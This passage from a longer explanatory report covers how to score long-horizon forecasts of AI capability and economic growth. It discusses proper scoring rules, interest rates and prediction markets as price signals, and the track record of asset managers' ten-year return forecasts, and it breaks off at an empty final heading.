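# Scoring long-horizon forecasts of AI capability and economic growth without a market price

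## What scoring a forecast requires, and what a price series supplies

Scoring a forecast means giving it a number once the outcome is known, so that people can compare forecasters and decide whose next forecast to trust. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where the outcome is known the next day and a forecaster can make hundreds of forecasts a year. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effect on economic growth often look ten to fifty years ahead. A forecaster may make only a handful in a career and may not live to see the outcomes.

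Suppose an economist expects the US economy to grow by 2% in 2050 and an AI researcher expects 10%. A finance ministry wants to know today, or by 2035 at the latest, which of them forecasts better. People who disagree about a company can at least watch its share price while they wait, but nobody trades the 2050 growth rate. How much the lack of a price matters to the ministry depends on what scoring a forecast requires and which of those requirements a price would have met.

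### Scoring rules

The 2% and the 10% are point forecasts, so they don't show how sure each forecaster is. They are also ambiguous, because someone who puts 90% on growth of 2% and 10% on growth of 30% has a median of 2% and a mean of 4.8%, and could honestly state either. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that squared error suits a forecaster who states the mean, and absolute error one who states the median. A scorer who wants a single number therefore has to say beforehand whether it should be the mean or the median.

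A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question this is a single probability, and for a growth rate it is a curve. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a rule proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

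The oldest example is the Brier score, from 1950. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

Brier score = (p − y)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. To see that the rule is proper, let q be what the forecaster really believes. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

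= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at p = q. Our forecaster's expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for an exaggerated report of 90%.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. The linear score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, lists it as a rule that people use although it is not proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects to score 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

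The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better, although Waghmare and Ziegel reverse the sign so that lower is better, and both conventions are in use. The 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes, a contrast that *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) also draws. A Brier score cannot be worse than 1, while the log score is minus infinity if the forecaster gave zero probability to the actual outcome.

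The choice between the Brier and log scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose 99 of 100 events happen, and one forecaster claims certainty every time while another says 80% every time. The first has the better Brier score, 0.010 against 0.046, where lower is better. On the log score, where higher is better, the one miss gives the first an average of negative infinity, while the second averages −0.24. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so a scorer has to choose the rule before seeing the outcomes, with the decision in mind. The Brier score's limited penalty for a confident miss is a drawback for rare events with enormous consequences.

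For a number such as a growth rate, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Write F(x) for the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} for a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

which amounts to asking "will growth be below x?" for every x and adding up the Brier scores. Lower is better, and the units are those of the outcome. Say the economist puts all probability on 2%, and the AI researcher splits it evenly between 2% and 10%. If growth turns out at 3%, the economist scores 1 percentage point and the researcher 2. If it turns out at 8%, the economist scores 6 and the researcher still 2. (For a forecast with all its weight on one number, the CRPS is just the absolute error.)

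Surveys rarely collect a whole curve. More often they ask for a few quantiles, such as the growth rate that the respondent thinks has a 90% chance of being too high. The quantile score, or pinball loss, handles these. In the form that *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) gives, a stated quantile x at level τ scores

(1{y ≤ x} − τ)(x − y).

If a forecaster's 90% quantile for growth is 5%, the pinball loss is 0.2 when growth is 3% and 1.8 when growth is 7%. Because a miss above the quantile is penalized nine times as much as an equal miss below it, forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating a number they expect growth to exceed only one time in ten. The pinball loss averaged over all levels τ is half the CRPS, so a set of quantiles can be used to approximate the CRPS.

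### Calibration, baselines and skill

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About a fifth of the events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose recessions begin in one year out of five. A forecaster who says 20% every January is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to the base rate. Another forecaster says 60% in one year out of four and about 7% in the other years, and recessions begin at those rates. Both are calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score, 0.107 against 0.160, because proper scores reward sharpness (how concentrated the forecast is) as well as calibration.

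The first forecaster is useful all the same, as a baseline: a simple rule, such as the historical average or a trend line, that a forecast has to beat. Skill is the relative gain over such a reference, and where a perfect score is zero, as with the Brier score and the CRPS, *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) and most of the literature compute it in effect as

skill = 1 − (forecast's average score ÷ baseline's average score).

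The second recession forecaster has a skill of one third. Out-of-sample R², which finance uses to evaluate return forecasts, is skill computed with mean squared error as the score.

Dividing a forecaster's score by a baseline's can reward misreporting, and the *Forecasting* survey counts the Brier skill score among the improper rules. Suppose that on a single question the baseline is 10% and a forecaster believes 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's Brier score is only 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's score by 100. The forecaster's best report is then about 0.5%. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't distort the incentive, because the baseline's score doesn't depend on the forecaster's report. A sensible scorer therefore rewards people on the difference and computes the ratio afterwards, over many questions, for description.

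All of this works on averages. Propriety is defined by expected scores, so the worse forecaster may well score better on a single outcome. The economist's and the AI researcher's forecasts for 2050 can be scored against only one outcome.

### What a price series adds

A forecaster of stock returns gets four things from the market that the scoring formulas do not supply.

| | Return on a stock index | GDP growth | AI capability |
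|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed outcome | Yes, from recorded prices and dividends | Mostly; statisticians revise the figures for years | Depends on the definition |
| Marking of open forecasts | Daily | Quarterly | Irregular, as new models appear |
| History for a baseline | About a century | Long, but almost all of it from before modern AI | A few years on any one test |
| Cost of being wrong | Traders lose money | Usually none | Usually none |

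In place of prices, researchers have collections of stated forecasts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put 172 questions to 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the tournament. Since 2025, the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks a standing group of experts new questions about AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public about growth and employment.

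For forecasts of AI capability, the most serious gap is the lack of a clear outcome to score against. One XPT question about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. That rule is workable, but two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2030 and still expect different answers from Bostrom. GDP is a much clearer outcome, although a forecast of "growth in 2050" needs to specify a country, a price adjustment and which release of the data to use.

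Asset managers publish ten-year return forecasts, called capital market assumptions, and when the decade ends nobody disputes what the index returned. The long horizon still leaves few outcomes to score, since a century of data contains only ten separate decades. Daily prices help less than they seem to, because they show the return so far but not the return over the remaining years. Three years of high returns can mean that the forecast was too low, or that the market has become expensive and the next seven years will be poor. Ten-year return forecasts are therefore a useful comparison, because they show how much difficulty remains even when the outcome, the data and the incentives are all in order.

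### Whether interest rates already price transformative AI

Long-term interest rates might supply the market price that these forecasts seem to lack. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers two extreme cases: aligned AI that pushes growth in world GDP above 30% a year, and unaligned AI that causes human extinction. Either prospect weakens the motive to save, because an extra dollar in twenty years is worth little to people who expect to be much richer by then and nothing to people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers must offer more, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises.

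The textbook version is the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% goes with a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% with a real rate of 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. Chow and colleagues support the link with inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates preceded higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and with inflation surveys from 89 countries. They concede that the bond observations overlap and are correlational. They regard stocks as a worse gauge because extinction risk lowers share prices, while faster growth may raise or lower them, since it raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount profits.

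Low 30- to 50-year real rates leave more possibilities open than the two Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which were that transformative AI is far off or that markets are badly wrong. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain that a safe bond's price is the average, over possible futures, of what a dollar will be worth to investors in each, and that this worth could be zero after extinction or in a world without scarcity. If nothing else changes, a probability p of such a future before the bond matures multiplies the price by (1 − p), which raises the yield on a 30-year bond by −ln(1 − p)/30 a year. A 10% chance adds about 0.35 percentage points, a 25% chance about 1 point, and a 50% chance only 2.3 points.

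Those movements are small compared with the effects of everything else that influences bonds. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He also said that long-term rates had risen about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. He takes current rates as evidence against explosive growth soon, but thinks growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. The median forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues are lower, at 2.5% a year and around 4% if AI progress is rapid, so they would also be hard to detect.

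A further objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" can mean different things. The Ramsey rule depends on the value of an extra dollar to the person spending it, and GDP need not track that value closely, for instance if AI brings wholly new goods that people would pay a great deal for.

More troubling for anyone who hopes to read forecasts off the bond market, recent work finds rates moving the wrong way. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, they used the forecasting platform Metaculus and its median date for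 the arrival of general AI. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases after which that date moved earlier. (Even this sorting depends on the definition. On other questions about AI capability, the 13 "bad news" releases also looked like good news, though less of it.)

Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 or 2.9 points, which is hard to believe, and they consider other explanations. AI may shift wealth away from the households that price safe bonds, or towards rich households that save more. It may also make government debt safer by improving public finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* develops the fiscal explanation, in which tax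 revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, so yields can fall while investors raise their growth forecasts.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, test whether AI news can explain the recent rise in the natural rate, r*. This is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, and many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A 2026 Reuters column attributed the rise to AI, which is a popular explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four market-based estimates of r* over three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates rose by 1.16 points on average from their low points to September 2025, but fell by 0.28 points within the AI windows. They acknowledge that this method would miss beliefs that spread slowly, through earnings calls or rumour. Björkegren,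 in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models with openly available weights, so adding up the changes across all releases may hide movements that cancel out.

Scoring a growth forecast against an interest rate requires an agreed rule for converting the rate into a growth expectation. Economists currently disagree on whether higher expected growth implies higher or lower rates. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while Fed Chair Kevin Warsh holds a view that implies a lower one. Rates are still decent evidence against confident predictions of explosive growth within a few years, but they cannot be used to decide between forecasts of 2% and 5% growth.

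### Why long-dated prediction markets misprice

A prediction market could in principle trade contracts on the disputed quantity itself. Such a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and people commonly read its price as the event's probability. Page and Clemen (2013) examined more than 500,000 transactions on contracts of this kind. They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated near expiry but significantly biased for events further off, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high.

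Long-dated contracts are mispriced mainly because they tie up traders' capital. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at $0.50 and believes the true probability is 60%. If it settles tomorrow, the expected gain of ten cents is excellent. If it settles in five years, a bond at 4% would have earned nearly eleven cents on the same money without the risk, so the trader doesn't buy and the price stays wrong. Maresca also sets out an argument by Antweiler for why prices err towards 50%. At a price of 20 cents, a buyer risks 20 cents and a seller 80, so a mispricing of two cents yields the buyer about 11% and the seller 2.5%. Buyers therefore act on mispricings that sellers would ignore, which pushes low prices up. At high prices, the asymmetry is reversed and pushes prices down.

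In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Their main example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The "no" side traded around $0.96 for months, which would imply a 4% chance of his return if the discount were ignored. Correcting for the discount removed 48 to 88% of the link between horizon and underpricing in near-certain contracts. The discount is much larger over decades. A trader who wants 4% a year would pay at most 39 cents in 2026 for a certain dollar in 2050, so any price between 39 cents and a dollar is compatible with complete certainty.

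Paying interest on open positions is the obvious fix. The prediction market Kalshi has done so since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, which is too recent for a proper test on long contracts. Maresca simulated such a test, using language models as traders and a true probability known to the experimenter. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of error, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had measured. Interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging for horizons of a few years, but simulated traders may behave more consistently than human ones, and the two-year horizon is much shorter than 25 years.

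Interest does not help with outcomes that leave nobody to collect. A contract that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its buyer whatever the probability. A contract that pays out on survival does not help either. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio between the prices of two assets paying on the same date depends only on scenarios in which money still has value. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2050 pays in all of those scenarios, as does an ordinary bond, so the two should trade at the same price whether investors put the chance of extinction at 1% or 60%.

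## How decade-long return forecasts are scored

Asset managers and the consultants who advise pension funds have published ten-year capital market assumptions for long enough that many of the ten-year periods have ended. Each yearly set gives an expected return, a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) and correlations for each major type of asset. Clients use these figures to decide how much to hold in stocks, bonds and property. *Endurance Under Pressure*, the 2026 set from the large manager BNY Investments, covers roughly 80 asset classes.

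### How firms build the forecasts

Most institutions use much the same model, as Alpha Architect notes in its summary of Dahlquist and Ibert's *Institutions' Return Expectations Across Assets and Time* (2025). For stocks it amounts to

expected return = dividend yield + growth + change in valuation.

The first two terms come from a textbook formula for the price of a stock. If next year's dividend is D, dividends grow at rate g forever, and investors require a return R, the price is P = D/(R − g), so R = D/P + g. The last term accounts for the fact that investors may also pay more or less for each dollar of earnings after ten years.

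Suppose stocks yield 1.5% and earnings grow by 5% a year. If valuations don't change, the forecast return is 6.5% a year. A common measure of valuation is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides the price by average earnings over the past ten years. Masturzo (2025), in *Asset Allocation Interactive at 10 Years*, put the ratio for US stocks at around 35, against an average of 28 since 1995 and 17 over its whole history. If the ratio falls to 28 over ten years, the forecast drops by 2.2 percentage points, to 4.3% a year. If it falls to 17, the forecast drops by 7 points and becomes slightly negative.

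So two firms with the same data can publish very different forecasts in good faith. Dahlquist and Ibert trace the disagreement over stocks to this last term. Some institutions treat the price-earnings ratio as a random walk, which makes today's level the best guess for the future, while others expect it to move back towards its average to varying degrees.

Bond returns are easier to forecast, because the starting yield predicts most of the return. If interest rates rise, a bond fund's existing bonds lose value, but the fund reinvests its income at the higher rate. Over a long enough holding period, the two effects roughly cancel.

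### The archive

For *The Subjective Risk and Return Expectations of Institutional Investors*, Couts, Gonçalves and Loudis (2023) collected the risk and return assumptions of 18 asset managers and 16 consultants from 1987 to 2022. The horizons run from 4 to 30 years, with ten years the most common. The institutions wrote these documents for their own business rather than for a researcher's survey, often with a dedicated team and citations to academic papers. Few fields have dated, numerical ten-year forecasts of the same things from many institutions.

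The archive contains less data than its date range suggests. A single institution supplies all the data before 1997, and no year includes more than 24 institutions. *Reality Check*, an analysis by the fund manager Dimensional, searched the published materials of 62 firms for ten-year forecasts covering 2014 to 2023 and found usable ones from ten of them.

The forecasts also need converting to a common basis before anyone can compare them. Portfolio Optimizer's *Capital Market Assumptions*, a blog post from a software vendor, describes the main steps. Most firms forecast returns before inflation, but a few forecast them after it. Some state an arithmetic average and others a compound return, which is lower by about half the variance (1.3 points a year for an asset with 16% volatility). "Developed equities" may or may not include the United States. For emerging-market stocks, the ten-year return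 to 2024 differed by about 3 points a year between dollars and local currencies. Overlooking such differences could easily introduce errors as large as the gaps between firms' forecasts.

### Absolute error and the range of forecasts

A set of assumptions can be right in some respects and wrong in others. A Society of Actuaries (1998) newsletter listed several things to check afterwards, including the level of returns, the spreads between assets, the risk and the range of outcomes. Level is the obvious place to start. For forecasts f and realized returns r, the mean absolute error over n forecasts is

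MAE = (1/n) Σ |f − r|

and lower is better. It is easy to read, because the units are percentage points of return.

Dimensional's ten firms forecast that US stocks would return between about 5.5% and 7.7% a year over 2014–2023. The actual return was 11.5% a year, so even the most optimistic firm was 3.8 points too low. Over the decade, the forecasts compound to a gain of 70 to 110%, while investors made 198%. All the forecasts for emerging markets were too high. The average error was a little over 4 points a year across all stock markets, about 1 point for US property shares and a little over 5 for commodities. Errors for bonds and inflation ranged from 0.1 to 3 points.

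Bond returns vary less than commodity returns, so anyone's forecast of them would have a smaller error. The firms' smaller error on bonds therefore doesn't show that they understood bonds better. Judging skill from absolute error requires a baseline, and Dimensional's comparison doesn't include one. The long-run average return on US stocks is roughly 9 to 10% a year, and a forecaster who had quoted that average at the end of 2013 would have beaten all ten firms. The same forecast would have been badly wrong for the decade to 2008, when US stocks lost more than 1% a year. One decade is only one outcome, so it is little evidence of whether the firms' method or the historical average is the better guide.

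Mike Sebastian used a different measure in a 2022 paper, *How Accurate are Capital Market Assumptions, and How Should We Use Them?* He checked whether each asset class's return fell between the lowest and highest forecasts for it. Range coverage is the share of returns that do. His data came from Horizon Actuarial, a consultancy that has surveyed investment firms about their assumptions every year since 2010. LeCompte reports in *Useless Asset Class Return Forecasts?* that the ten-year returns for 14 of 15 asset classes fell outside the range of the 17 responses to the 2012 survey.

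Even excellent forecasters could score almost as badly, because each firm states only its best single guess. The range of those guesses shows how much the firms disagree, not how uncertain they are. If all 17 knew the true expected return and stated it, the range would have no width and nearly every outcome would fall outside it. In Dimensional's figures for US stocks, the firms' forecasts ranged from 5.5% to 7.7%. Suppose the true expected return was 6.6%, the middle of that range. With a yearly volatility of 16%, the ten-year average would have a standard deviation of about 5 points (16 divided by the square root of ten), so it would land within the range only about one time in six.

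The measure is more informative for bonds, because their ten-year returns are much easier to predict. Dimensional found that returns on both government bonds and investment-grade corporate bonds fell outside the whole range of forecasts, and that most firms' forecasts were too high. These misses are harder to attribute to ordinary volatility.

Sebastian's follow-up paper, which Portfolio Optimizer discusses, scored the 2013 forecasts of 19 firms and the average of those forecasts. Using the average avoided the worst individual forecasts, such as one for emerging-market stocks that was about 3 points too high, but the average was still unreliable in most asset classes. Portfolio Optimizer adds that one observation per asset class may be too few to draw a conclusion.

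### Interval coverage

Firms do say how uncertain they are, since they publish a volatility beside each expected return. If a firm's forecast is f and its standard deviation for the ten-year return is s, then

coverage = share of outcomes with f − s ≤ r ≤ f + s.

If returns are normally distributed and s is accurate, coverage should be about 68%. Unlike the previous two measures, it rewards forecasters for stating their uncertainty honestly.

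The consultancy Callan has checked its own record this way, with projections going back to 1989. In the latest edition of its post *How'd We Do?*, actual returns fell within one standard deviation of its projections about 75% of the time across 20 asset classes. The post also tracks a portfolio of 60% global stocks, 30% US bonds and 10% property. The clear misses were the decades ending in 2008 and 2009, which both included the dot-com collapse and the financial crisis.

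Whether 75% coverage is good depends on the width of the band. If the projected volatility is 12%, the band for a single year is 12 points on either side, but the band for a ten-year average is only about 4. A ten-year average should almost never leave the wider band, so 75% coverage would be a serious failure. Against the narrower band, it is slightly better than the target. Callan says only that the band uses its projected standard deviations, which could mean either. It probably used the narrower band, because the wider one would not have produced the misses. With a forecast of, say, 8%, the wider band would extend down to -4%, and a portfolio with 40% in bonds and property did not lose money over those two decades.

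A firm can also improve its coverage just by publishing a wider band. Scoring both ends of the band with the pinball loss removes that incentive, because the loss penalizes unnecessary width as well as misses.

Callan's *A Deeper Look at How We Did With Our Capital Markets Assumptions* breaks the record down by asset. Bond returns were mostly within the band, though usually toward its low end, and property returns exceeded the projections in every decade ending in 2019 or later. Errors like these partly cancel in a mixed portfolio, so Callan forecasts portfolios more accurately than single assets. It therefore helps to know whether a forecaster's record covers portfolios or single assets.

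Stated volatilities are also useful because people can test them long before the ten or twenty years are up. Advisor Perspectives' *Questioning the Accuracy of Capital Market Assumptions* (2023) gives an example. In 2021, 24 firms in the Horizon survey expected, on average, that US corporate bonds would return 3.4% a year over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 5.5%. In 2022 such bonds lost roughly 15%. One bad year hardly contradicts a 20-year average, but this loss was more than three standard deviations below the forecast, which would happen less than once in a thousand years under a normal distribution. So after twelve months there was strong evidence against the firms' risk estimate, while their return forecast could still prove right. In a check of its own five-year forecasts, the consultancy Meketa (2025) found that investment-grade bonds had fallen well over one standard deviation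 below the forecast and were still outside the expected range after a partial recovery.

### Rank order and regression slope

An investor who is dividing money among assets may care less about the level of returns than about which assets do best. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Number the n assets by forecast and again by outcome, let d be the difference between an asset's two positions, and compute

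ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

Masturzo scores Asset Allocation Interactive, a free online tool from his employer, the investment firm Research Affiliates, with a simpler count. He ranked 18 assets by the return the tool forecast in 2014 and by their actual return over the following ten years. Twelve finished within two places of their forecast rank. One bad miss was US large-company stocks, which were forecast to rank ninth but finished first. Emerging-market stocks were forecast to rank first but finished sixth. Masturzo rates the result as "not too bad", but concedes that a portfolio built on these forecasts would have held too much in emerging markets and too little in US stocks and bonds.

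Random guessing would put fewer than five of the 18 within two places, so twelve is far better than chance. But beating chance is easy, because investors generally expect stocks to return more than bonds over ten years, and simply ordering assets by risk would get much of the ranking right. Couts and colleagues find that more than three-quarters of the variation in institutions' expected returns reflects compensation for market risk. A rank score therefore also needs a baseline, and ordering by risk is the natural one.

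Regression uses the sizes of the forecasts as well as their order. One fits the line

r = a + b·f

through past forecasts and outcomes. Ideally the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, so that a forecast of 5% precedes an average return of 5%. A slope below 1 means the forecasts differ from one another too much, and a slope above 1 means too little.

For US bonds, Masturzo finds a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.42 points, and the forecasts account for 75% of the variation in ten-year returns. For US stocks, the slope is 1.6 and the intercept is 3 points, so a forecast of 4% went with an actual return of about 9.4%. Masturzo attributes the intercept to investors paying more and more for each dollar of earnings, which added 3.4 points a year. The slopes for other stock markets are between 0.5 and 0.6, so when the tool's forecast for emerging markets was 2 points higher than usual, investors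 earned about 1 point more than usual.

The R² of such a regression measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, wherever that line lies. A firm whose forecasts were always exactly 5 points too low would have an R² of 100%, so readers also need the intercept and slope to judge the forecasts' accuracy.

### Out-of-sample R² against the historical average

Out-of-sample R² does penalize a wrong level, and it includes the baseline that the other measures lack. If m is the average return in the data up to the date of each forecast, then

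out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σ(r − m)².

A perfect forecaster scores 100%. One who does no better than the historical average scores 0%, and one who does worse scores below zero, with no lower limit. The measure squares the errors, so large misses lower the score disproportionately.

Masturzo supports his firm's approach with a back-test that four finance academics published in the *Financial Analysts Journal* in 2024. They simulated a forecast of US stock returns for each starting year from 1891. Each forecast is the sum of the dividend yield at the time, average dividend growth up to then, and a change in valuation, which is predicted from a version of the CAPE using a regression on earlier data. Over the period to 2020, the model had an out-of-sample R² of about 31% for ten-year returns and 37% for twenty-year returns.

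The gain looks smaller in percentage points. The best model's ten-year forecasts missed by 3.5 points a year on average, against 4.2 for the historical average. A miss of 3.5 points turns an expected return of 7% into 3.5% or 10.5%. An average miss of about 4 points, like that of Dimensional's ten firms on stocks, is therefore ordinary. The improvement over the historical average began only around 1940. Not every reasonable-looking model helps; for example, a regression on the dividend yield alone scored −12% at ten years.

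The models did worst at short horizons. The average R² across all 15 models the academics tried was about 9% at ten years and under 2% at five. Valuations can stay high or low for years, and a single crash affects a five-year return more than a twenty-year one. A longer horizon can therefore make a forecast easier, but it leaves fewer separate outcomes for scoring it.

### How the same forecasts pass and fail

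There are so many measures that a forecaster who chooses one after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the forecasts look good. In this invented example, two firms forecast yearly returns on four assets, and the historical average is used as a third forecast.

| | Outcome | Firm A | Firm B | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 5% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Corporate bonds | 6% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
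| Property | 8% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Stocks | 10% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Mean absolute error (points) | | 4.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Regression R² | | 100% | 55% | 99% |
| Out-of-sample R² | | −540% | 30% | 0% |

Firm A ranks the assets correctly and gets the gaps between their returns right, but all its forecasts are 4 points too low, which gives it by far the worst out-of-sample R². Firm B makes two mistakes in the ranking, but its forecasts are closest to the actual level of returns.

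Which firm is better depends on how the forecasts are used. Firm A's are ideal for someone dividing a fixed sum among the four assets, because only the differences between returns matter. A pension fund working out how much its members must contribute needs the level of returns, and Firm A's forecasts would have led it to collect far too much. The finance ministry choosing between growth forecasts of 2% and 10% also needs the level, so it would learn little from a forecaster's success at ranking countries by growth. As with the choice between the Brier and log scores, whoever commissions the forecasts should name the measure and the baseline in advance.

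Masturzo's review uses several measures to score forecasts, but nobody had said in 2014 which of them would count as success. It covers five-year and ten-year horizons, and reports averages within bands of forecasts, slopes for each asset, rank order and average deviation. It sorts the results under "the good", "the not too bad" and "the ugly", which is more candid than most marketing.

### Published forecasts and back-tests

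Research Affiliates launched its tool in 2014, but the sample for most of Masturzo's results starts in 1990, so the "expectations" for the first 24 years are forecasts the model would have produced had it existed. A ten-year forecast made after the launch could only just have come due by the time he wrote, so almost all the slopes and intercepts come from simulation. The article's disclosures describe the results as relating to "a hypothetical model of past performance". The ranking of the 18 assets is the main exception, if Masturzo used the figures the tool displayed in 2014 and not those from a later version of the model.

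The academics' back-test is more careful, and it is "out-of-sample" in the precise sense that each simulated forecast uses regression coefficients estimated only from earlier data. The choice of model, however, relied on hindsight. John Campbell and Robert Shiller introduced the CAPE in 1988, after a century of returns had shown that high valuations tend to precede poor returns, so no forecaster in 1891 could have used it. The academics also compared 15 models and singled out the best performer, but by their own tests it was not reliably more accurate at ten years than a simpler model based on yield. Some of its lead over the others is probably luck.

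The same problem arises when a forecaster uses a back-test to design the forecast. *Capital Market Assumptions for Equity Markets*, a 2023 paper from Monash University, tests a CAPE model and a building-block model on past data and picks one for each market. This is a sensible way to choose, but the winning model's past accuracy overstates its future accuracy because the model was chosen for how well it fit the past.

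Published forecasts avoid all this but provide far fewer outcomes. Dimensional and Sebastian each had one decade to score, while the back-test covers 130 years. A record of published forecasts also has to be authentic. Couts and colleagues worried that institutions might send them "historical" projections that came from current models. Pension funds often reprint their consultants' assumptions in their own reports, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only those copies and got similar results. Callan displays two decades of its past projections on its website, which leaves less room for doubt. A growth or AI forecaster can get the same protection at almost no cost by leaving a dated copy with someone else.

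### Whether institutions' expectations predict returns

Couts and colleagues ran the largest test of published assumptions. They had too few years of data to score ten-year forecasts directly. Even at a three-year horizon, their longest series contained fewer than 12 independent outcomes. They therefore converted the long-run forecasts into forecasts for the following year.

Converting a ten-year forecast into a one-year forecast assumes that expected returns drift back to their average at a steady rate, which can be estimated from how quickly the forecasts change. If an institution's ten-year forecast is above its usual level, its implied forecast for next year must be further above, because expected returns in later years will be closer to normal. The researchers averaged these implied forecasts across institutions and compared them with the next year's return in excess of cash.

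The slope was 1.04 and the intercept close to zero, about what unbiased forecasts would produce. The out-of-sample R² against historical averages was 12.6% for differences between asset classes and 12.9% for changes over time. Results at three years were similar. This is a strong result for return forecasting, and it comes mostly from forecasts that institutions had published. But it covers only one-year and three-year returns and relies on an assumption about how expectations fade, so it does not show how accurate the ten-year forecasts were over ten years.

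Institutions knew that riskier assets return more, and their forecasts rose and fell at roughly the right times, but they showed little skill at judging which assets were mispriced. Part of an expected return is compensation for market risk. The remainder, called alpha, reflects a view that an asset is cheap or expensive for its risk. Couts and colleagues found almost no relation between the alphas that institutions expected and those that followed. Forecasts that set every alpha to the same number would have been more accurate.

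Testing forecasts against returns from before they were made can make them look more accurate than they are. When the researchers compared expected alphas with the full history of returns, including years before the forecasts, the two seemed to agree. The agreement disappeared when they used only later returns. Institutions had apparently estimated alphas from past data, so testing the forecasts on that same data mostly checked the institutions' calculations.

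Dahlquist and Ibert compared institutions' expected premiums on stocks, cash and corporate bonds with "objective" premiums, which are statistical estimates using data available at the time. The two moved one-to-one. Both rose in bad times and fell in good ones. In an earlier study, summarized in Swedish House of Finance's *Understanding Asset Managers' Expectations and Their Impact on Portfolios* (2023), they had found that retail investors do not share this pattern. Agreement with a statistical model is weaker evidence than agreement with outcomes, because institutions that start from the same yields and valuations as the model could share its mistakes.

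LeCompte reports that Andonov and Rauh, who studied 228 US public pension funds between 2014 and 2017, found that funds extrapolate from past returns. A past-year return that was 1 point higher went with an expected return that was 0.25 points higher. *Institutional Investors' Subjective Risk Premia* (2024), by Couts, Gonçalves and colleagues, examines why managers and consultants disagree. Views about alpha explain a much larger share of the disagreement between institutions than of the changes over time. Firms therefore disagree partly about alpha, which they forecast worst. This fits Dimensional's finding that no firm in its sample was consistently more accurate than the rest.

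### Who does the scoring

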